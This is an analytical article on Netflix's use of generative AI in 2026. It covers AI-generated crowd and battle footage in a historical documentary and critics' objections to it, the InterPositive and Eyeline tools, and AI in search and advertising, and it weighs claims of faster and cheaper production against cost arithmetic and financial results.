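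Netflix called these shots "worldbuilding", a word that normally refers to inventing the setting of a fantasy or science-fiction story and is a little odd for a documentary. A matte painter also has to guess what stood on some corners in 1776, but the painter decides on each building and may ask a historian, whereas a model fills the corner with something plausible without anyone deciding what belongs there.

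### From one building to whole sequences

Netflix's examples from 2025 were smaller. That July, Sarandos told analysts that the makers of *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series, had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Netflix said it was the first final footage made with generative AI in any of its original series or films. Sarandos also said the sequence took far less time than usual. Lang mentioned this claim when he reported the July 2026 figure.

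Simulating a building's collapse is a good first use for a video model. The conventional method is slow because it breaks a digital building into thousands of pieces and simulates how each one falls. Viewers don't care where any particular brick lands, they don't have to recognise a face, and dust soon covers most of the frame.

The filmmakers had much less freedom in de-ageing the cast of *Happy Gilmore 2*, because many viewers remember what the actors looked like in the 1996 original. Netflix (2025) didn't explain how they divided the work between generative AI, other machine learning and Eyeline's 3D recording of the performers. In de-ageing, a recording can supply the actor's expressions and head shape, while a model supplies younger skin. Artists then have to keep that skin consistent as the head turns.

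For *Billionaires' Bunker*, the producers only needed still images of wardrobe and set ideas. An error such as a sixth finger doesn't matter in a costume sketch used for planning, so the tools could do this well before they could handle the other uses.

The July 2026 examples are more ambitious than these because they involve large numbers of people moving at once, which is close to the worst case for a video model. The tools have clearly improved, though Netflix also chooses which examples to discuss.

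### What critics made of the recreated history

The first reviews of *The American Experiment* appeared before Netflix disclosed the 17 minutes. The Week's round-up of reviews, *The American Experiment* (2026), reports that Carol Midgley of The Times thought the battle scenes were brilliant. Mangan found the series compelling on American ideals but so full of detail that a viewer might go numb, and she missed the flair of Ken Burns's series on the same war. Paolo Kagaoan had seen two of the five episodes when he reviewed the series for In The Seats in *Freedom* (2026). He called the result "quite passable" and wrote that the re-enactments convey the brutality of revolution.

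None of these complaints is about artificial-looking pictures, which is mild evidence that the footage was convincing, or at least that it went by too quickly to bother anyone. We can't conclude much more, because Midgley may have been praising scenes that were filmed with actors rather than generated with AI.

After the disclosure, a critic in POV Magazine, a Canadian documentary magazine, accepted that the generated footage doesn't interfere with the real interviews, so the series appears to keep its "contract with the viewer". But the critic also found this worrying, because brief crowd shots and stock-like images give viewers no reason to ask how they were made. The article calls this a "shrewd and calculated" way of getting audiences used to AI.

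The article's critic also raises a more basic objection, questioning how a picture from a model trained on other people's work can count as documentation if a documentary presents life as it happened. The critic makes an exception for animated documentaries, reasoning that an animator's drawing is human work and often conveys a subjective experience.

By that standard, re-enactments with costumed actors aren't documentation either, and documentaries have used them for decades. Nobody filmed the American Revolution, so few adults will mistake moving pictures of it for archive footage. But generated footage can make a guess look like knowledge. Adding 2,940 people and the rest of New York to an obvious re-enactment with 60 people in front of one house front makes it look much more like a record of the day, although the makers have no more evidence about who was standing there. The series also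 includes real footage of recent events, such as the protests over immigration raids in Minneapolis that PhillyVoice mentions, so viewers have to tell real footage from generated footage.

POV Magazine noted that *The American Experiment* and *Brasil 70* drew less anger than two earlier documentaries, and attributed this to a change in attitudes. The earlier films were *What Jennifer Did* and *Roadrunner*, a 2021 film about the chef Anthony Bourdain whose director used AI to imitate his voice. 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* reported that the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, was concerned that undisclosed AI images would create "a false historical record". Attitudes may have softened, but the cases also differ. Viewers can mistake a fake photograph of a living woman for evidence about her, or an imitation of Bourdain's voice for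 a real recording, while a generated crowd around an actor playing Washington implies nothing comparable about anyone.

This difference also came up later in 2026 with another Netflix documentary, *14th*, in which the director Ava DuVernay used generative AI to give archive photographs an illusion of depth and make the people in them move. Monica Castillo, writing in The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (2026), called the effect ghoulish and argued that DuVernay could have staged the scenes with actors or left the photographs as they were. The same site headlined its review *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026). DuVernay replied in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026) that the technique had brought people "closer to that time in history". It may have, but the added movements,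 unlike the photographs, are not historical evidence.

Openness about using AI probably also affects the reaction. *On This Day... 1776* is a series of short videos about the revolution from Time magazine and the director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup. It has photorealistic scenes with AI versions of Washington, Thomas Paine and Benjamin Franklin. Its makers announced it as an AI project from the start, according to Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026). *The American Experiment* had been out for three weeks when Netflix told shareholders about its 17 minutes. In his June interviews with Pozirekides and PhillyVoice, Knappenberger discussed the history and the people he had spoken to, and didn't mention generative AI.

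Sarandos defended the footage in July by saying it had let Netflix widen the scope of the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. That didn't address the critics' concern about evidence. The makers of *Declarations* at least addressed it by starting from an artist's own portraits and having historical advisers review every image. *The American Experiment* featured dozens of historians on camera, but Netflix didn't say in July whether any of them had checked the generated crowds and battles.

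## How the figure fits Netflix's wider AI strategy

Netflix's count of roughly 300 titles seems to cover productions that used generative AI from any supplier. In the July interview, Sarandos named InterPositive, Eyeline and "our animation lab" as sources of Netflix's own tools. He said they were "all working together to drive innovation", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, but he didn't say how many of the 300 titles had used any of those tools. InterPositive can't account for much of the total, because Netflix had owned it for only about four months. Eyeline, a much larger and older business, may account for more.

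### InterPositive

Affleck started InterPositive in 2022. When Netflix announced the purchase in March 2026, he said his team had first filmed its own training material on a soundstage, in conditions close to a real production. It then used the footage to train a model on the visual logic of filmmaking, such as how light falls in a scene and how one shot has to match the next. Developers of general video models often use existing video without asking its owners, so filming original material avoids some legal trouble. But a soundstage can yield only a small amount of footage by the standards of video models, so InterPositive may also have built on a general model that someone else trained, though this is a guess.

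InterPositive then uses a production's dailies, the raw footage from each day of a shoot, to build a model for that production. This gives the model examples of the actual sets, costumes, lenses and lighting. In post-production, the filmmakers can use the model for tasks such as correcting the lighting, replacing a background or filling in a shot that the crew didn't get.

Suppose the sun goes in while a conversation is being filmed outside a café, leaving one actor's close-ups sunny and the other's grey. A colourist can brighten and warm the grey shots, but can't easily add the hard shadow that the sun would have cast across the actor's cheek. A model can use several sunny takes from the same table as good evidence of how that shadow should look, and it can work from the actor's real performance. This is a narrower job than generating a crowd from a written description, because the software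 has to make up less of the image.

Netflix planned to offer the tools to filmmakers who work with it, not to sell them to other companies. Some had tried them by mid-April, and Sarandos said in that month's interview, transcribed in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), that creators who spent time with the tools were interested and that adoption was gaining momentum. He didn't name a production that had used them.

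Fortune put the reported price at up to $600 million, about 3% of what Netflix spends on programmes in a year. That is a lot of money for a company with a team of 16, even though "up to" usually means that part of the price depends on later events, such as whether the founders stay or the product meets certain targets.

### Eyeline and the animation lab

In a footnote to its October 2025 letter, Netflix defined Eyeline as its "VFX [visual effects], technology and innovation company". Much of the business comes from Scanline VFX, an effects company with German origins that Netflix agreed to buy in 2021 and that was known for simulated floods and collapsing buildings. Fortune noted that Netflix has since combined its effects and production operations under the Eyeline name. Eyeline now has a research group, stages for volumetric capture and effects artists who deliver finished shots. A producer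 can hire Eyeline to do the whole job, unlike InterPositive, which supplies a tool for filmmakers to use.

Eyeline's researchers publish papers, so outsiders can learn more about their methods than about InterPositive's. They contributed to the work described earlier on shifting a video model's starting noise to control movement. *FlashDepth* (2025), by Gene Chou and colleagues, describes a way to estimate how far away everything in a video is, at roughly cinema resolution and fast enough to process 24 frames a second. Effects artists need this information to put a digital soldier behind a real tree but in front of a real house.

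In *Virtually Being* (2025), Yuancheng Xu and colleagues worked on keeping a person recognisable in generated video. They recorded performers with many cameras at once and used the recordings to teach a video model what each performer looked like from every side. They could then generate clips with a chosen camera movement in which the performer stayed recognisable as the view changed. In 2026, Netflix researchers also released VOID, a model that removes an object from a clip along with its physical effects on other things. If an artist removes a man holding a guitar, for instance, the guitar should fall.

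Most of this research is about giving artists finer control over a clip. A method that works in a paper may take years to become reliable enough for effects artists to use, and the papers don't show that anyone used these methods on the 300 titles.

The animation lab is harder to describe. Sarandos mentioned it in half a sentence in July, without explaining whether it makes tools for animators, programmes of its own, or both. Netflix does have a commercial reason to want one. In the same interview, Peters said that animated series and children's and family programmes take about 5% of content spend and should bring in 8% of viewing hours this year. Live events take about the same share of spending and bring in about 1%. (He was arguing that hours aren't the only measure of value, and that both are worth the money.)

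Animation also suits generative AI in some ways, because artists already make most of it on computers and there is no camera footage to match. But audiences know an animated character's face very well, and it has to look the same in more than a thousand shots. If a generator slightly changed the distance between the eyes from one shot to the next, artists would have a lot of repair work to do.

### Reasons for owning the tools

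Netflix could have left this work to other companies. Effects houses sell finished shots, AI firms sell access to video models by the month or by the clip, and many of Netflix's production partners presumably use both.

Eric Sheridan of the investment bank Goldman Sachs asked about the decision in April. Sarandos replied that InterPositive differed from other AI video applications because it had a "proprietary technology that was created specifically for filmmakers". Peters added that, in general, Netflix looks to develop its own technology where it has unusual data on a large scale and large products or business processes to which it can apply the technology. Netflix had given much the same reasoning in its October 2025 letter, before it bought InterPositive.

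Producing programmes easily passes the second half of the test, because a company that makes hundreds of titles a year can pay for a tool once and use it on all of them, which no single producer could do. It passes the first half less convincingly. Netflix's most unusual data shows what viewers watch, when they stop and what they choose next, which is valuable for recommendations but doesn't help with production tasks such as relighting an actor's face.

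Netflix also has a great deal of footage, though its contracts with actors and producers may limit how it can use that footage for training. Even a big library may not be enough. Lionsgate, the studio behind *The Hunger Games*, agreed in 2024 to have the AI company Runway build a model based on its films, and the project reportedly ran into trouble partly because the library was too small.

Confidentiality is a better argument for Netflix having its own tools, although neither executive made it in April. A partner who uses an outside service has to check its terms against Netflix's guidance, and those terms could later change. Netflix can set the terms for its own tools, which matters a lot for a film whose dailies would be valuable to thieves.

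The tools may also help Netflix attract filmmakers. In April, Sarandos said that winning competitive projects is "not just about paying the most" because relationships matter. A director who likes InterPositive and can only use it at Netflix has one more reason to return. But the restriction could put others off. Most directors, editors and effects artists work for several studios, and few will want to learn a system they can't use on their next job.

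The most serious objection is that outside tools improve very quickly. Google, ByteDance and other developers can spend far more on video models than Netflix is likely to, and they can spread the cost over millions of customers. A few hundred productions a year is a small market by comparison, so the argument from scale partly works against Netflix. A tool designed to address weaknesses in today's models may also become unnecessary when someone else fixes them. If general video models learn to relight a face properly, Netflix will have less reason to maintain a special one for filmmakers.

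Peters made a related point about media mergers in October 2025. In TheWrap's *Netflix Q3 Revenue Climbs 17.2% to $11.5 Billion*, he argued that a company doesn't improve "simply by buying another company that is also still developing those same capabilities". Less than five months later, Netflix bought InterPositive, which was still developing its capabilities. He was talking about much bigger deals, and a small purchase can save a year or two of work, but his warning applies to technology companies at least as well as to studios.

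Netflix doesn't have to compete with the big developers on everything, though. For the research on controlling movement with noise, Eyeline's team added its own method of control to CogVideoX, an openly available video model from a Chinese company. Netflix could do this with all its tools, keeping the controls and the secure workflow in-house and replacing the underlying model whenever another developer releases a better one. On this view, Netflix has good reason to own the parts that filmmakers use directly, but much less reason to train large video models from scratch. Netflix hasn't said which of these it is paying for.

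### Finding programmes and selling advertising

An artist who generates a crowd with AI changes the programme for everyone who watches it. The AI that Netflix (2026) described elsewhere in the July letter, for its own service and for advertising, leaves the programme itself unchanged. Better search, for example, may help more people find it.

Netflix wrote that it was using large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to improve how members discover titles and to understand their preferences better. It didn't describe the method. A traditional recommendation system relies heavily on viewing patterns. If people who finished one thriller also finished another, it suggests the second to anyone who liked the first. This works badly for a new title that hardly anyone has watched. A language model can process a synopsis or a script and identify a series as a slow revenge story about boxers,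 which gives the system information it can use on the day of release.

Peters gave another reason in April, saying that the newer systems make it easier to add different types of programme. That would be useful to Netflix, which now offers podcasts, games and live sport alongside films. He also said the new capabilities had already increased engagement in the previous quarter, but gave no figure.

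The July letter also announced voice search and "AI-powered natural language search". The latter lets members ask for "something funny about a family, but not for children" without knowing a title or an actor. Software that only matches words would probably return a lot of cartoons, because it would look for "funny" and "family".

Netflix said it had extended its AI tools to every stage of an advertising campaign. An advertiser might use them to choose an audience and a budget, adapt its advert to different formats, adjust the campaign while it runs and get a report at the end. Netflix also said it was making more of its advertising space available "programmatically", meaning that software handles the buying. Advertisers were buying space this way long before generative AI, and the letter doesn't present it as an AI product.

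Some uses are hard to classify. In January, Netflix (2026) wrote that it had begun testing tools to help advertisers make custom ads from its intellectual property, such as the characters and settings of its series. These tools generate new images that viewers will see, but the images are for advertising and don't change the series itself. Translated promotional material is similar. Subtitles are closer to the programme, because a viewer who doesn't speak Korean depends on them to follow a Korean drama.

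Investors can check the claims about advertising more easily than those about production, because Netflix reports advertising revenue. In July, Netflix listed AI tools among the reasons its advertising business was growing. *Netflix postQ* (Ansari and Savla, 2026) puts second-quarter advertising revenue at $618 million, up 79.8% from a year earlier but 7.2% below analysts' expectations. That was about 5% of total revenue.

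In October, Netflix cut its advertising forecast for 2026 from about $3 billion to about $2.7 billion. Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026) reported that the company blamed a slower-than-expected rollout of some advertising products. These may or may not have been AI tools, and growth of around 80% for the year is still very fast. But the advertising forecast included an amount and a deadline, so it was clear three months later that Netflix would miss it, whereas the company set no such target for generative AI in production.

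### What changed from letter to letter

The July letter, which included the count, was the fourth shareholder letter in a row in which Netflix discussed AI, and each had a different emphasis.

| Letter | Making programmes | Finding programmes | Selling advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Younger faces in *Happy Gilmore 2*; costume and set ideas for *Billionaires' Bunker*; guidance for partners | Better recommendations; a trial of conversational search; translated promotional material | Tests of new formats; faster media plans |
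| January 2026 | Better subtitle translation | Tools for presenting titles to members | Custom ads based on Netflix's programmes; faster campaign planning |
| April 2026 | Purchase of InterPositive; "potential" to get more from content spend | Better recommendations; tests of conversational search; promotional material | No use of AI named |
| July 2026 | Roughly 300 titles; better, faster and cheaper work; three named productions | Language models; voice and natural-language search | Tools from planning to reporting |

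In January, Netflix seemed to retreat from discussing its use of generative AI. It named no production that had used the technology and wrote nothing about generated footage. AI also didn't come up in the earnings interview, judging by S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). Analysts asked several questions about Netflix's plan, abandoned in February, to buy the film and television company Warner Bros., and others about viewing, live events, advertising and games.

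But Netflix was already preparing to buy InterPositive. Its January forecast included about $275 million of acquisition-related expenses, and in April Neumann revealed that these covered InterPositive as well as Warner Bros. Netflix hadn't yet announced the InterPositive deal when it made the forecast, so the January letter was a poor guide to the company's interest in AI filmmaking. For the same reason, a quarter in which Netflix says little about AI is weak evidence that its interest is low.

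Netflix first claimed that generative AI made production cheaper in July 2026, when it wrote of "a lower cost than traditional methods". In October 2025, it had written about helping creators achieve their visions and make "more impactful" titles. In April, Netflix (2026) hoped to make its spending on content "even more impactful". The tools may have improved enough between October and July to justify the new claim. Netflix was also writing to investors who had seen revenue growth slow from 17% to 13% and would have welcomed news of lower costs.

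Netflix mentioned InterPositive on the first page of its April letter but not in the main text of its July letter, and Sarandos discussed it that day only because an analyst asked. In October 2025, Netflix said its guidance for partners would help them use AI "responsibly", but it didn't mention the guidance in its next three letters. It also expected to be testing and developing "dozens of ad formats by 2026", but didn't report in those letters how many it reached. Conversational search progressed from a trial in October to further tests in April and what seems to have been a regular feature in July.

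By October 2026, executives had more urgent things to explain than the AI figure. Cheng and Manfredi (2026) reported in *Netflix Explains How It Will Fix Its Growth Problem* that Netflix shares had fallen 45% in 12 months and that the company discussed better programmes, possible add-on services and the long-term prospects of advertising. Netflix had also just replaced Bela Bajaria, its chief content officer, with Peter Rice. He took charge of series, films and live events worldwide on 26 October, so he is now responsible for many of the productions that use generative AI. Ortutay and Chapman reported that Netflix tied its plan to cut nearly 1,000 jobs to wider "organizational changes", and they didn't link the cuts to AI.

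### Disney and Amazon

Other studios have disclosed their AI plans in different terms, so it is hard to rank them against Netflix. Disney's best-known move was a December 2025 agreement to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The deal was mainly meant to let fans make short videos, not to supply Disney's own film crews. It collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. A studio that had built its productions around Sora would have been in serious trouble, which is another argument for owning at least part of the technology.

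Amazon's approach has been more like Netflix's. Reuters reported in February 2026 that Amazon MGM Studios, the company's film and television business, had set up a group to develop AI production tools and planned to begin a closed trial with outside filmmakers in March. Amazon's main example was *House of David*, a biblical drama whose makers said they had used generative AI in more than 350 shots of its second season, all of which would together count as one title under Netflix's measure.

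## Whether the work was faster and cheaper

Netflix has given figures for the speed or cost of generative AI in two cases. In July 2025, Sarandos told analysts that the makers of *El Eternauta* had finished the collapsing-building sequence ten times faster than they could have with conventional effects tools. In July 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, he described the 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* as "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options". Netflix gave no figure for the broader claim in its letter.

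The *El Eternauta* number measures only time. Sarandos said the series couldn't have afforded the sequence at the conventional price, but he didn't give that price or say what the sequence actually cost. Netflix's public evidence on cost is therefore one ratio from one documentary series. Without a dollar amount, that ratio could mean a saving of $100,000 or several million.

### Half the cost of what

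"Previous options" could mean a quote from an outside effects company, Netflix's own estimate of what the work would have cost, or the bill for similar footage in an earlier series. These figures can differ a lot. An outside company's quote includes its profit and an allowance for changes the director requests, and Netflix may leave both out when it calculates the cost of in-house work.

Documentary makers also had a much cheaper option already, moving a camera slowly across a painting while an actor reads a letter. Next to that, 17 minutes of generated crowds and battles would seem expensive. Sarandos was presumably comparing the generated footage with conventional digital effects, but it is unclear whether the producers would ever have paid for 17 minutes of those.

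He didn't say who did the measuring in either case. Netflix's own Eyeline worked on the *El Eternauta* sequence, so Netflix was the customer, the supplier and the source of the figure. The figure may still be right, since Netflix probably knows better than anyone how long its effects work takes, but nobody with a reason to argue for a lower number seems to have checked it.

The comparison also depends on whether Netflix included failed attempts. Suppose an effects company charges $10,000 a shot for a sequence of 40 shots, or $400,000 in all. With AI, each shot costs $4,000, but ten never look right and artists have to redo them conventionally at full price, which brings the total to $260,000. An executive could honestly quote a saving of 60%, counting only the 30 shots that worked, or 35%, counting the whole sequence.

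Staff time raises the same problem. Somebody has to choose among dozens of clips, check the uniforms and clear the tool with Netflix's lawyers, and people whose salaries aren't in the effects budget do much of this work. Netflix has also had to spend money on the tools themselves, by paying researchers at Eyeline and buying InterPositive, and a cost figure for one production is unlikely to include any share of that.

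"Twice as fast" and "half the cost" may describe the same saving, because most of the cost of effects is artists' time. If a team finishes in ten weeks instead of 20, its wage bill also halves. In 2025 the director James Cameron, who sits on the board of the AI company Stability AI, said the industry needed to halve the cost of effects by having artists complete shots twice as fast. Netflix's numbers match that goal, which may be a coincidence. They are also round numbers, and Sarandos may have rounded them for an audience of investors.

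Finally, Netflix chose the examples, and in July 2026 it gave a saving for only one of roughly 300 titles. Even if some productions saved half and others lost money on tools that didn't work, the company could still have found an impressive case to tell analysts about. The 17 minutes are decent evidence that large savings are possible on some footage, assuming the figure is roughly right, but poor evidence about a typical title.

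### Cheaper, sooner or possible at all

In two sentences of its letter, Netflix grouped together three different benefits. The only one that is a saving in the ordinary sense is getting the same shot for less money. The other two are getting the same shot sooner and getting a shot that the production would otherwise have left out.

If a sequence would cost $400,000 by conventional methods and $200,000 with AI, including every failed attempt, the effect on the budget still depends on what the producers would have done without AI.

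| Without AI, the producers would have | Spending without AI | Spending with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the sequence anyway | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 less |
| Dropped the sequence | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 more |

The claim that AI produced the sequence at half the cost is true in both rows. But in the second row, the production spent more money and made a better programme. This may well be worth it, and directors will often prefer it, but an investor hoping for lower costs would be disappointed.

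In a middle case, which is probably common, the producers might have settled for a $100,000 version with fewer extras and tighter framing. Using AI then adds $100,000 to the budget and replaces a modest scene with a grand one.

Suppose Netflix's producers make ten of these $200,000 sequences, each of which would have cost $400,000 without AI. If they would have made seven of them anyway, AI reduces total spending from $2.8 million to $2 million. If they would have made only three, it raises spending from $1.2 million to $2 million. The break-even point is five. In general, AI reduces total spending only if the share of sequences that producers would have made anyway is larger than the AI price divided by the conventional price.

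The letter and the interview differ slightly in wording, and the difference matters somewhat for cost. If productions would have lost key shots without the tools only "in some cases", the phrase used in the letter, the tools probably save money overall. If it was "in many of the cases", as Sarandos put it in the interview, they may save little or even add to spending. He was arguing that the tools are good for filmmakers, but his stronger wording weakens the case that they save money.

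According to Sarandos, neither of the series in Netflix's numerical examples could feasibly have had this footage without AI. If so, the conventional versions would never have been made, and Netflix was comparing an actual cost with a hypothetical one. Perhaps some of the documentary's 17 minutes would have been made anyway and the rest were extra. Both of his statements about the documentary could then be true, but he didn't say how many minutes fell into each group.

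Finishing the effects five weeks early doesn't bring a programme out sooner if other work, such as the music, sound mixing or translation, still needs those five weeks. But when the release date is fixed, speed can matter more than cost. *The American Experiment* had to be ready for an anniversary, so a cheaper crowd scene that arrived in August would have been too late.

A shorter schedule also ties up Netflix's money for less time, but the benefit is small. If a production has cost $10 million and Netflix's cost of capital is 5% a year, releasing it a month earlier is worth about $42,000.

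### From one sequence to $20 billion

The analyst Sean Diffley had asked about savings on the whole $20 billion content budget. To get from a cheaper sequence to a cheaper year, one has to know how much of the budget the technology touches:

total saving = share of the budget affected × saving on that share

Halving the cost of 5% of a $20 billion budget would save $500 million, or 2.5% of the total. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of the budget. These figures are illustrations, since Netflix has published neither the share affected nor the cost reduction.

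| Share of spending affected | Saving if cost falls by a quarter | Saving if cost halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $100 million |
| 5% | $250 million | $500 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 20% | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The share of the budget that generative AI affects also limits the savings. If it affects 5% of spending, it can't save more than 5%, even if that work becomes free. A tenfold improvement on one collapsing building can save less than halving the cost of a documentary's crowds if the crowds cost much more to begin with.

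Generative AI probably affects a much smaller share of Netflix's $20 billion in spending than the figure of 300 titles might suggest. The total includes licences for programmes that other companies finished long ago. It also includes live events, and using AI to generate crowds will not reduce what the National Football League charges for a game. Even on a new drama, much of the money goes on actors, writers, crew, locations and sets.

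Effects budgets vary widely. An often-quoted breakdown of the costs of *Spider-Man 2* (2004) lists about $65 million for visual effects out of roughly $200 million, or about a third. The film is old and unusually effects-heavy, so that share is more useful as an upper limit than as a guide to Netflix's slate. A romantic comedy might spend a few percent, mostly on changes viewers never notice, such as removing a modern sign. AI also can't yet do all of the effects on any film. If effects made up 10% of spending and AI could halve the cost of a third of them, the total saving would be about 1.7%, or $330 million.

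We can also estimate the savings from Sarandos's example, using the earlier estimate of 255 shots in the 17 minutes. If each shot had cost $10,000 by conventional means, the total would have been $2.55 million, and halving it would have saved about $1.3 million. If all 300 titles saved that much, Netflix would save about $380 million, or 1.9% of its content spend. But the price per shot is invented, and most of the titles surely have far less AI footage than the one Netflix chose to talk about. Some of the savings also wouldn't be real because, as noted above, without AI producers would have dropped some of the shots.

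Both estimates put the savings for now at hundreds of millions of dollars at most, which is a lot of money but a small percentage. They cover only effects, and faster work in areas such as editing, sound and planning could add to the total. A director who uses generated images to plan a chase well might save a day of filming, which can be worth more than any single effects shot. It would be very hard to prove, though, that she would otherwise have needed that day.

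Independent measurements would be much better than this arithmetic, but good ones are scarce. Studios keep budgets confidential, effects companies don't want rivals to see their prices, and nobody makes the same shot twice to compare costs. A proper test wouldn't be especially difficult. A studio could choose 100 shots before anyone knew which would suit AI, randomly assign half to a team using AI tools and half to a team without them, and have an outside accountant record all the hours, including those spent on rejected work. Netflix makes enough programmes to do this, and may have done something like it privately.

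### Where the savings would go

Sarandos told Diffley that savings "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service", so Netflix doesn't intend to spend less. If AI saved 2.5% of a $20 billion budget, Netflix would still spend $20 billion and get about 2.6% more programming. Sarandos expected this to attract more viewing, which would bring in more revenue and profit. Shareholders would benefit eventually, but only if members value the extra programmes.

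Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, gives Netflix's spending on content as $16.2 billion in 2024, $17.1 billion in 2025 and up to $20 billion in 2026. If those figures measure the same thing, spending will rise by as much as 17% in 2026, after rising about 6% in 2025. That increase is equally consistent with what Sarandos said about reinvestment and with AI having saved nothing.

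Sarandos gave a lower growth figure because he was referring to content expense rather than cash spending. He said content expense would grow about 10% this year, compared with an average of 8% over the last five years. Cash spending is the money that leaves Netflix in a given year, while content expense, or amortization, spreads the cost of each programme over the years in which the company expects people to watch it. Netflix forecast that cash spending would be about 1.1 times amortization in 2026. Sarandos also said that Netflix grows content spending more slowly than revenue, which it expected to rise 13% to 14%. That was true of content expense but apparently not of cash spending.

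The profit forecast shows no sign of AI savings either. In January, well before Netflix claimed that generative AI was lowering costs, it forecast an operating margin of 31.5% for 2026, up from 29.5% in 2025. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* links that forecast to growth in content amortization of about 10%. *Netflix post earnings review* (Otto, 2026) noted that analysts had expected 32.7% and that Netflix planned to spend more on entertainment and product. Netflix kept the 31.5% target in its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and repeated both the margin and amortization forecasts in July.

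If AI had produced a large, unexpected saving in the first half of the year, and Netflix had kept the money, one of these forecasts ought to have moved. With revenue of about $51 billion, cutting expenses by $500 million would add roughly one percentage point to the margin. But the forecasts could have stayed the same even if AI did save money. Netflix may have allowed for the savings in January or, as Sarandos suggested, already put them into other programmes. Accounting also delays the effect, because Netflix doesn't start amortizing a title's cost until members can watch it. Savings made this autumn on a series due out next spring can't improve the 2026 margin.

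It is thus convenient for a company to say it reinvests the savings, because outsiders wouldn't expect to see them. Netflix could make the claim testable by publishing the cost per hour of comparable programmes, such as successive seasons of the same series, before and after their makers adopted the tools. Even then, actors' pay usually rises from one season to the next, so analysts would have to separate the effect of those raises from the effect of the tools.

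### The share price in July

Investors had no obvious reaction to the news about AI. Estrada (2026) reports in *Netflix stock hits a 52-week low after earnings* that Netflix shares closed at $74.35 on 16 July, before the results came out, and then fell another 8% to 9% in after-hours trading. They were already about 44% below their June 2025 peak.

Analysts mostly blamed other things for the fall in Netflix's share price. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* (2026) attributes it mainly to Netflix's decision to publish its viewing report less often. Netflix had stopped reporting subscriber numbers the year before and encouraged investors to look at viewing instead, so cutting back on viewing data added to the suspicion that business was getting worse. Morningstar's analysts thought the market had overreacted.

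Growth was the other big concern. Ansari and Savla reported that Netflix's third-quarter forecasts for revenue, operating income and margin were all below analysts' expectations. Analysts then lowered their estimates of full-year advertising revenue by 7.8%, to $3.02 billion. Second-quarter free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, was nearly 38% below expectations. Ansari and Savla attributed this partly to higher investment in content, while Netflix cited tax payments, some related to the fee it received when its deal for Warner Bros. collapsed.

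Eric Clark, a portfolio manager quoted by Estrada, was more positive. He liked Netflix's steady cash generation and improving margins, and described the company as largely left out of the rally in AI shares. This suggests the market placed little value on Netflix's AI plans, but it doesn't show whether the savings are real, because a share price reflects everything investors learned that afternoon. A saving on 17 minutes of a documentary was unlikely to outweigh slower growth in a business with annual revenue of $51 billion.

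### The October results and the job cuts

Xinhua reported that Netflix's operating margin rose to 34.6% in the third quarter, from 28.2% a year earlier, and that operating income grew 37% while revenue grew 11.8%. The margin also beat Netflix's July forecast of 33.2%. These results, published on 20 October, seem at first to be better evidence of falling costs.

However, most of the margin's improvement on the previous year comes from a tax charge, not AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Netflix recorded a charge of about $619 million over a tax dispute in Brazil. Without it, that quarter's margin would have been about 33.6%, and the increase a year later would have been one percentage point instead of more than six. Generative AI might have contributed to that one-point increase, as might higher prices, advertising or the timing of expensive releases.

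Netflix also left its full-year margin forecast at 31.5%, despite the good quarter. With its revenue forecast, this implies a fourth-quarter margin of about 26%, slightly less than its July forecasts had implied. One reason, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Netflix Q3 2026* (2026), is that Netflix expected the cost of cutting staff to hurt fourth-quarter results.

The shares fell again, by 4.1% to $65.90 in after-hours trading, according to Ortutay and Chapman. They quoted John Belton of Gabelli Funds, who said investors were worried about soft viewing, slowing revenue growth, a slower outlook for margins and changes among content executives. Ross Benes of the research firm Emarketer was concerned about the lower advertising forecast. The company expected revenue to grow 11.5% in the fourth quarter, compared with 17.6% a year before (Manfredi, 2026, *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue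 As Growth Questions Remain*). None of this suggests that investors were counting on AI to lift profits soon.

Netflix announced on 14 October, six days before the results, that it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs. The choice of departments doesn't suggest a link to the claims about faster and cheaper production. In a memo reported in ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026), Sarandos and Peters wrote that most of the cuts would be in the product, technology, legal and human resources teams. Those teams don't build digital crowds, and outside companies, whose artists wouldn't appear in Netflix's staff numbers, do much of the effects work on its programmes.

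The two executives attributed the cuts to discipline about where to put people and money. In the passages quoted in CBS News' *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows*, they called the business "strong and growing" and promised to keep investing in areas that would improve the service, but did not mention AI. Netflix may have decided that it needs fewer programmers and lawyers because they can use generative AI too, but that would reduce the cost of running the company, separate from any savings on the 300 titles.

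## Whether the tools help creators or replace them

Most of the cost of visual effects is artists' time. If Netflix really made 17 minutes of footage at half the usual cost, people probably spent fewer hours on it than a conventional version would have taken. Sarandos didn't discuss this in the July interview, where he described generative AI as a help to artists. He had taken much the same view a year earlier, when he spoke of "real people doing real work with better tools", according to GamesRadar's *Netflix chief claims generative AI will make their content "better"*.

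### Sarandos's argument

The July 2026 version of his argument, as transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence, has five steps:

1. Great work needs great artists.
2. AI doesn't change that.
3. AI gives artists better tools.
4. With better tools, artists make better programmes in less time.
5. Netflix therefore gets more for every dollar it spends on programmes.

Few people would dispute the first step, but it doesn't establish how many artists a programme needs, or which kinds, since a great series could credit 600 people or 200.

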